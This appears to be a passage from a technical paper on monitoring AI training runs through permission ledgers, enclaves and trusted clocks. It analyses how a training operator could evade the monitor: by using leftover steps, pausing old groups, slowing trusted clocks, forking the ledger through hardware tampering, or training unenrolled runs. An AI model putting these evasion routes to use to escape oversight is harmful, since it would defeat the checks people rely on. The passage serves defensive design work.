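An operator can still run a branch for up to one interval. Each time the monitor replaces a group, the old group may have unused steps left, so a run with 419 restarts would give the operator 419 chances to do this. The operator cannot join these branches, because no later group can obtain the key to what the branches saved. Each branch stays within 100 steps of a checkpoint in the ledger.

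Each permission contains a hash of the training data, which limits these branches further because an old group can only carry out steps that the monitor had already approved. Providing this hash is easy when the developer has prepared the data in advance, but harder in reinforcement learning, where the model learns from its own attempts and much of the data does not exist until the step begins. In that case, the monitor could approve the tasks and the program that scores them, but not the exact data.

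If a permission is limited only by a number of steps, the operator can pause an old group for a week and then let it use its last 100 steps. A monitor that must ensure the old group has stopped before starting a new one therefore needs permissions that expire at a set time, which require a clock that the operator cannot slow down. *T-Lease* (2021) rules out the operating system's clock for this purpose and considers only time sources in the processor and TPMs. An enclave could ask an outside time server, but Eichner and colleagues point out that the operator can delay the reply, leaving the enclave's clock behind the actual time.

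Fernandez and colleagues assume that each trusted clock may differ from the true time by up to *ε*, so two clocks may differ by up to 2*ε*. The monitor would have to wait at least 2*ε* longer before starting a new group.

Google's key service relies partly on the operator's incentives to keep its clock accurate. The service records the latest time it has seen and never goes back to an earlier one. If the operator sets the clock far behind, new keys look expired to phones, which stop uploading. If the operator sets it far ahead, new keys are not yet valid, and the service erases the keys to older data. But Eichner and colleagues concede that an operator can slow the clock after phones have uploaded their data, which keeps that data readable for longer than promised. A training operator would have the same motive to slow the clock and would usually have no phone uploads to lose.

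The record also doesn't cover checkpoints from before it began. If the monitor joins at step 50,000, the operator may already have a readable copy from step 49,000 and can continue training it elsewhere. The record should therefore begin with the run's initial random weights, which inspectors would have to be able to reproduce under Shavit's proposal. If a run starts from an older model, that model needs a record too.

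If the operator hosts every endorser, it may be able to fork the ledger by tampering with the hardware. Keeping the decryption keys on the monitor's own machines limits the damage, because a forged ledger entry does not reveal a key. If the key service also runs on the operator's hardware, as Google's does, the same attack could defeat both protections.

Finally, the operator could train a model without enrolling the run. In Google's system, an unapproved program is of little use because it cannot decrypt the phones' data. But an AI developer usually has its own training data and can start from new random weights on machines that never contact the monitor. The ledger would have no gap to reveal such a run, because none of the run was ever recorded there. To find it, the monitor would need the chip inspections or physical measurements discussed in the previous section.
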